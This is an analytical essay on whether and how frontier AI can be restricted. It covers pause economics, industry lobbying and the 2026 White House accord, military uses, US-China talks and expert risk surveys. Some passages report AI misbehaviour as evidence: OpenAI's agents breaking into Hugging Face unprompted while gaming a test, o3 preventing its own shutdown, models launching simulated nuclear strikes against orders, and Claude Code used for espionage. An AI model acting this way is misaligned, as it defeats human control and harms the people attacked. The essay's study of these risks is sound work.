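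Supporters of restriction reply that an accident would also lead to lost benefits. Japan got almost 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster in 2011. It then shut its reactors one after another, and none ran for nearly two years from September 2013. Japan could burn more imported gas and coal, but an economy that relied on AI might have no such substitute.

Suppose a catastrophe would destroy all the benefits of AI and has a 20% probability without a delay. Going ahead then keeps 80% of the expected benefits. A two-year delay keeps 90.7% of their value if there is no catastrophe, so delaying preserves more expected value if it cuts the risk below about 11.8%. If the initial risk were under 9.3%, even eliminating it would not make up for the benefits lost to the delay. But such a catastrophe would destroy much more than the benefits of AI, so a smaller reduction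 in risk would justify the delay.

The scenarios in both models of a pause are well past the break-even point. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if countries race and 6.7% if they keep to a two-year pause. Gan's policy cuts it from 75% to 8%. These figures are scenario outputs, not measurements, and Gan's rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If such research proved unproductive, a delay would postpone the benefits and leave much of the danger in place.

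## Whether AI companies gain or lose from regulation

A restriction on AI could harm a country while benefiting its AI companies. A pause, for example, could deprive patients of better medicine for years but leave AI companies richer, since they could keep selling existing models without paying for the next training run. Because companies can delay or weaken rules, governments find it easier to restrict a technology when its makers expect to profit from the restriction.

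### Why some industries have supported controls

A company has reason to support a rule that also binds its rivals, because it may lose customers if it adopts a safety measure alone. It may also support a rule if it can sell a replacement for the restricted product, or if it fears that an accident will ruin public trust in its product and bring harsher laws.

DuPont at first lobbied against regulating CFCs. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, it took out newspaper advertisements promising to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes as the threat of new rules faded. It supported international limits in 1986, but in early March 1988 it still told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning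 over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would phase CFCs out.

Scholars disagree about why DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (1997), by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, argues that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity, because CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits and a ban would push customers towards newer gases that sold for more. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to the science and the threat of American regulation, and stresses that the replacements were not ready when the company changed its mind. On either account, an international rule suited DuPont better than an American one, which would have left its European competitors free to keep selling CFCs. DuPont could also afford the loss, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales.

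American chemical companies made a similar calculation about the Chemical Weapons Convention. They earned almost nothing from weapons and disliked being linked to them. Their trade association helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets, and in 1997 it lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, and the association estimated that American firms could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. American drug companies, which saw no similar financial benefit, opposed routine visits under the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention.

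Encryption companies had no comparable reason to support export controls, which restricted American firms but not their foreign competitors. The controls also made the companies' customers less safe. Vermeer writes that they slowed the spread of strong encryption inside the United States and left weak "export-grade" options in technical standards. Researchers were still linking those options to security holes in 2023. Vermeer attributes the collapse of support partly to officials who stopped consulting the private sector, and he warns against AI policies that set national security against economic strength.

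### How interests differ within the AI industry

Frontier developers have the strongest reason to want rules that bind everyone. The median leading model has stayed on top for only about seven weeks, so a company that delayed by six weeks on its own could lose most of a typical lead. If all of them delayed by six weeks, their order would not change. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree among themselves to hold back their products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

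The other motives are weaker. If governments restrict more capable models, developers have no obvious replacement to sell, except perhaps AI that defends against attacks by other AI. Frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, whereas Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising and could bear a limit more easily, as DuPont could. An accident would hurt all of these companies. Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as though the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out, had been its own failure.

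Chip makers mostly stand to lose from regulation. Limits on training would reduce demand for their products, and American export controls stop Nvidia from selling to China while Chinese chip makers can take its place. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025 for roughly this reason. In the quarter when the US government restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

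Companies that publish open-weight models could not obey a rule to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. Vermeer expects governments to have trouble restricting open-source AI, as they did with open-source encryption. Chinese developers would also lose from the protections against distillation that Amodei wants.

### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The DuPont case would lead us to expect this from a company whose rivals had not accepted the same limit.

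Seven months later Amodei called for limits on the whole industry. His essay links to an open letter by AI company staff, *Pacing the Frontier*, and proposes three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help.
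- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and would match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

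Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported the same month that OpenAI wanted binding federal regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own delay of a model. If each company can be trusted to hold back when it should, a common rule adds little. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same competition. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises his view that one company breaking a voluntary promise is enough to put the public at risk.

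AI companies' responses to specific bills have been mixed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic risks, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such fines are small for companies of this size, which may help explain why the law met less resistance.

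Industry money has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's donations supported a different position from the one OpenAI had stated, although someone who supports a single federal law could consistently oppose many state laws. Meta set up political funds of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

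### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a joint commitment with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main terms. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
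- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

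The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it creates no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass different audits. None of the four layers limits how large a model a company may train or how soon it may release one. Signing required little change from a company that already had internal controls and outside evaluators, so the signatures are weak evidence that the industry would accept a binding limit. The accord does not cover chip sales, so Nvidia could sign it and still oppose export controls.

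### What support has cost so far

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a federal law. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block a model's training or use under certain conditions. The table compares four of his other proposals with what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

| Proposed legal rule | Anthropic's voluntary step |
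|---|---|
| Companies assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release | It has begun to assess its internal training and use |
| Outside evaluators have access like that of employees | Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have worked inside since mid-October |
| Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors | It plans to try a 14-day wait |
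| Companies slow down when capabilities pass set thresholds without matching safeguards | It has put off the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January |

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human help. Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei would put into law. The difference fits his argument that a company cannot go far alone, and it shows how much restraint he is willing to accept before his rivals do.

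These steps have required some sacrifice from Anthropic. InfoCom reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow. The training delay could shrink any lead Anthropic has, though it is partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft, which a company would want for commercial reasons anyway. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

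Other evidence suggests that the sacrifice has been modest. In November, Anthropic released two new frontier models and sold shares to the public for the first time. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the second essay, and that OpenAI also took steps to slow its development while continuing to release frontier models. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors think of the proposals, but they evidently did not expect them to ruin the company. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge is a better documented cost than any of these, and Nvidia opposed the rule.

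Amodei also says that restraint can help a company recruit. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. If he is right, competition for staff rewards caution. But it rewards practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, so it may be better at getting companies to use evaluators than to accept a long delay.

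### The capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the largest AI companies call for regulation partly because they hope friendly rules will strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would equal 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but half of revenue for one with $100 million. Amodei wants to block chip exports to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres, which would also hold back Anthropic's foreign rivals at Nvidia's expense. Chinese state media called his first essay an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

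One reply is that the rules can spare small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for lighter treatment of firms that are not at the frontier, and SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This addresses the worry about start-ups, but companies just behind the leaders would still reach the threshold while trying to catch up. A broader reply is that a selfish motive does not make a rule bad. DuPont may well have expected to profit from the end of CFCs, but the ozone layer is recovering.

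That reply works only if the rule reduces the danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that Amodei's would, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they warn that companies could carry on dangerously with official approval. Amodei's plan would make that harder by letting states pass stricter laws and by leaving companies that follow the federal rules open to lawsuits for harm. The threat of harsher laws may also explain some of the industry's interest in moderate rules. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

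Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, likes much of the essay but distrusts Anthropic. He says that the only federal bill it has backed was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. This criticism concerns federal lobbying, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts somewhat against his wider claim that the company resists oversight. Bullock proposes writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it. The next Congress may offer a chance to do this, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (Punto Informatico, 2026) notes that Trump could still veto the bill.

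## Military value

Governments have reason to resist limits on AI because it may help them win wars. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. For example, states banned bullets that leave glass in the body, which cause needless suffering because X-rays cannot find the fragments. States lost little by banning these bullets because they gave armies no advantage over ordinary ones.

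### Why states banned gas and kept the bomb

A single nuclear bomb can destroy a city, and no gas attack has come close to that. Yet most states have renounced gas while the nuclear powers keep the bomb, as Lamberth and Scharre note.

Military value explains much of the difference between the governance of chemical and nuclear weapons. Masks and protective suits weaken a gas attack, the wind can blow the gas back, and an enemy can reply with gas of its own. No city has a comparable defence against nuclear weapons. They can also deter an invasion without being fired.

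The comparison between gas and nuclear weapons shows that horror alone is not enough to bring about a ban. It cannot show that military value fully explains the contrast, because the two weapons differ in other ways. Lamberth and Scharre note that ancient prohibitions on poison prepared the way for modern bans on gas, and nuclear weapons had no such history. Fear of retaliation also helped restrain the use of gas, since many states had reserved the right to respond in kind.

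A weapon's value can also change after a ban, even if the weapon stays the same. Landmines became more valuable to some countries once Russia looked more threatening, and those countries left the landmine treaty.

### Valuable weapons that states have limited

States have accepted partial limits on even their most valuable weapons.

| Limit on | Agreement | What states gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
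| Number | The SALT and START treaties | Long-range missiles, and later warheads, above agreed ceilings | Enough to destroy each other |
| Kind | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Longer-range missiles, and missiles on ships and aircraft |
| Spread | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Most exports of missiles able to carry heavy warheads | Their own missiles |
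| Use | None, only custom | The use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945 | Their arsenals |

In every row, the states kept enough of the weapon to serve its main purpose, so these cases qualify the rule but do not overturn it. The export regime, which is not legally binding, still operates, but the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, American policy in the 1940s and 1950s aimed to preserve a large nuclear lead, but much of that lead was gone by the early 1960s. The two superpowers then built larger weapons, put several warheads on each missile and improved their defences, and the resulting instability led them to negotiate limits. If AI follows the same course, the leading country will have little interest in limits until it expects to lose its lead or sees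 that keeping it has become dangerous.

### What AI does for armed forces now

The clearest evidence of frontier AI's military usefulness comes from cyber operations. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite the disclosure in their case against an AI treaty, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They add in a note that independent reviewers reported checking only about 198 of the flaws by hand. They also say that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote most of the section containing this evidence and that they then edited it.

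After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it, reach the target and avoid detection. At least one government has already used AI for much of that work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 companies and government bodies. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. The AI mainly saved labour, which let a small team attack many targets at once. Models have improved since then, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could break into a real company without anyone telling them to.

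The evidence on intelligence and targeting mostly concerns software that sorts information for people. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, divides the work into sensing, making sense and acting, and relies on AI mainly for making sense. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American targeting cell of about 20 people, using software called Maven, could match the output of a cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of that reduction in staff came from image recognition and better data sharing, which do not require a frontier model. The wider programme has demonstrated fewer results, and in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to measure its progress.

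In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together they come to less than 0.1% of one year's American defence budget, which suggests that the Pentagon was trying the models out and did not yet depend on them. By early 2026 it cared enough about the terms of use to quarrel publicly with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

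The United States and China both plan to go further with military AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, intends to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. Neither intention is evidence of how well the systems work.

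### Forecasts of decisive advantage

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to defeat or disarm a rival. No publicly known military use of AI has provided one so far. Expecting AI to provide one requires extrapolation. If AI comes to do most research, the country with the best AI could improve its cyberattacks, missile defences and other weapons faster than anyone could respond.

Governments have misjudged the military value of new weapons before. Lamberth and Scharre write that Germany first used gas in the First World War because it was looking for a weapon that would win the war. Its enemies soon had masks and gas of their own, and the war lasted another three and a half years. The forecasts for AI could still prove right, and a government that waited for proof might then be too far behind to respond.

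A forecast of a technology's military value can prevent an agreement even if it is wrong, because governments negotiate according to what they expect. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments may find it easier to give up a weapon before their forces rely on it. For example, states agreed not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed before any of them had done so. The opportunity to reach such an early agreement on AI in cyber operations has probably passed.

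### Why a general-purpose technology is harder to limit

An AI treaty would have more trouble separating military from civilian uses than a missile treaty, which can leave airlines almost untouched, because one AI model can serve both. Training a model to write better software usually also makes it better at finding weaknesses in software, which one customer can repair and another can exploit. Dodge and Hochberg point out that a single model can draft legal documents, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment.

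Restraint is harder when the same AI advances have military and commercial uses, because a government that gives up a military advance may also have to give up a commercial one. The overlap also makes rivals more suspicious. A better Chinese chatbot may look to American officials like a better Chinese cyberweapon, even if the developer built it only to attract customers.

Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization". States have sometimes avoided banning a whole technology by banning one use of it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on a laser's power, so surgeons and factories could keep using lasers. The ban has held so far, but armies had many other ways to disable a soldier. A similar rule for AI would have to restrict uses that armed forces value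 more, and inspectors could not easily tell what a piece of software was for.

### Weapons that do not obey

AI's military value depends on it doing what its owner wants. A weapon that might ignore orders, start a war or turn on its owner is worth much less, however powerful it is. If advanced AI is that unreliable, two rival governments each have reason to fear their own system as well as the other's, and both may gain from a limit. The contest would then be closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

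Some experiments support the worry that AI models could disobey orders or escalate conflicts. When Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down, the model still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Without that instruction, it did so in 79. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful choices were more common. Xu and colleagues later tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

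These tests were simulations, and a model playing a president may behave differently from one in a military system with human checks. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence because it happened outside a simulation, but OpenAI's agents were trying to do well in a test, not resisting their owner in a war.

Dodge and Hochberg accept part of this argument. They cite the Palisade results, say that AI systems are, in layman's terms, developing "a mind of their own", and call it incredibly important to find some way of controlling AI's spread. They still want the United States to move as fast as possible, which makes sense only if it can control what it builds. The evidence they cite gives reason to doubt that it can.

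The risk of losing control of AI may give rival governments a shared reason to limit it, but this argument also has weaknesses. Many military uses tolerate failure. For example, a spy who breaks into four of thirty targets may be satisfied. Governments may also think the danger is remote, or trust their own engineers more than their rival's. If engineers learned to control these systems, the shared reason for limits would fade just as the systems became more useful in war.

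Rivals might also restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back from an aggressive bid for dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. But before sabotaging a project, a government would have to distinguish a bid for dominance from a large commercial training run, and a mistake could start the conflict it hoped to prevent.

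### How the two governments describe the race

President Trump presents AI as a contest that one country will win. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 26 September, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears about AI to what he regards as hoaxes, including climate change, and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he said there would be no second place, according to The Korea Times in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

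We would expect this attitude from a country confident of its lead, based on both the early nuclear period and Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning about races.

Xi sounds more cooperative in public than in Trump's accounts of his private views. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, but he did not offer to slow China's development. In May, Trump said Xi had told him that the two countries "are fighting for it", according to News' *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is* quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Trump is the only source for both claims.

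The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. In the official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

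Frudd quotes Bessent as saying that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Fear of losing control may therefore be enough to get governments to agree on what AI is allowed to decide, while leaving them free to make it as capable as they can.

### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China supports AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it "intends to cheat". They say American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet violations in the Cold War. The second is that China is behind, so anything that slows the leader helps it.

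Their evidence of an intention to cheat is indirect. They cite China's conduct in trade and the behaviour of other governments, but no plan to break an AI agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also reads the Cold War differently, as the fullest record of hostile superpowers designing limits they could check. For example, a Soviet missile permitted under the INF Treaty looked the same from outside as a banned one, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

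The Soviet Union cheated on arms treaties but did not always escape detection. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, violated a treaty that had no inspectors and stayed largely hidden for years. These cases suggest that a hostile government's willingness to cheat matters less when its rival can see what it is doing. For AI, that would favour limits on large training runs in known data centres over limits on small-scale research.

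The second reason is harder to answer, because a limit could help China even if China obeyed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a scenario in which both sides respect a pause and the leader's lead still shrinks. An American government that believes the race will have a single winner could refuse such a pause even if it expected China to comply.

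## Scientific agreement about the danger

How much military advantage a government will give up depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Most officials cannot judge the danger themselves, so they rely on scientists.

### How scientists shaped the ozone treaty

Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on expert advice, calls a network of influential specialists an epistemic community. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, an account of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical plan for addressing the problem. Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know where their own country's interests lie, so they ask these experts. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, and governments start to negotiate on the basis of their account. Haas adds that power still limits what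 experts can achieve. In the economic settlement after the Second World War, for example, specialists could agree only on matters removed from the main political fights.

The ozone treaty is one of Haas's cases. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. By then companies were making more than 800,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, up from 150,000 in 1960. The network Haas identified, charted in *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, included scientists at NASA, Harvard and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Chemistry. It also included two State Department officials, one of whom, Richard Benedick,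 became the chief American negotiator.

For the next eleven years the evidence was indirect and estimates varied widely. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16%, and in 1984 it lowered the estimate to 2% to 4%. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research but setting no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% in a decade, which no model had predicted.

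Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists were fully certain what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Scientists disagreed about whether the cause was chlorine, solar activity or air movements, and the research flights that would implicate chlorine were still under way. The protocol's first demands were modest, requiring industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes a series of revisions, the latest in 2016, that changed the targets and added chemicals.

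*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) credits the experts with informing governments and manufacturers and influencing the timing and strictness of the rules. Other works give the experts a smaller role. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) stresses the influence of chemical companies, and *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (Grundmann, 1998) argues that neither profit nor expert consensus alone explains the treaty.

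### Whether a catastrophe is possible

Experts agree more widely that AI could cause harm than they do about how likely that harm is or what to do about it.

The closest equivalent to the ozone assessments is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) published in February. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts found that AI systems had become better at working on their own and that a risk of losing control of them remained. They had full discretion over the text, so governments are not committed to its findings. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* page. Contributors to the 2024 interim version, *International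 Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, acknowledged that they still disagreed about capabilities, risks and remedies.

In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, made a more specific argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines whether recursive self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, which would compress years of progress into months.

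The model assumes that dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. A high β means that new ideas quickly become harder to find, and a high λ means that extra researchers help a lot. If AI did all the research, E would grow in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress would speed up if r = λ/β were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

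Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At the average values of λ and β, progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. But the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend below 1, so it is unclear whether progress would accelerate at all. The calculation also leaves out shortages of compute and data. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and claim only that an intelligence explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for.

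Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed warnings of extinction. He argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan, and that engineers could build safe goals into whatever replaces them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares many of LeCun's doubts about language models but has called for an international agency to govern AI. He thinks unreliable systems are dangerous too. People who doubt how capable AI will become therefore do not always oppose controls.

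### How likely it is

The research project AI Impacts conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 round, which was not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts asked respondents how likely they thought it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

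Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a much smaller poll by the news site Cybernews. The table compares these surveys with the 2023 round from AI Impacts.

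| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 got this question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Probability of catastrophe within five years from each of 24 risks, without new safeguards | At least 10% for 18 risks |
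| Cybernews, in Playtech | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 researchers | Could self-improving AI pose a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat, 7.8% not at all |

The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled, but the mean hardly changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. In 2023 the share who said 10% or more was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2024 it was 51%. The doubling may therefore reflect a fairly small change in opinion.

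Individual estimates also vary widely around the average. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

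Wording affects the answers as well. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put full automation of every occupation at 2098. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that questions about extinction encourage people to worry about it and distract from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%. That answers the complaint about wording, but Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

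Saeri and colleagues counted a risk as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so their 10% figure covers events far milder than extinction. Panel members also worried about different risks. Only 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. An epistemic community needs a shared account of causes. Ozone experts had one mechanism to test and one quantity to measure, while AI experts are discussing two dozen dangers with different causes.

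### What to do about it

AI researchers agree least about policy. In the 2024 round of its survey, AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about the future. Of the respondents, 34% chose a faster pace than now, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. However, 72% wanted more AI safety research.

Opinion may have moved since then. Nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted frontier development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to describe the same poll, but puts support for slowing or stopping at more than half. However, the poll's 103 respondents were volunteers, and the earlier survey asked different people a different question, so comparing the two cannot establish a trend.

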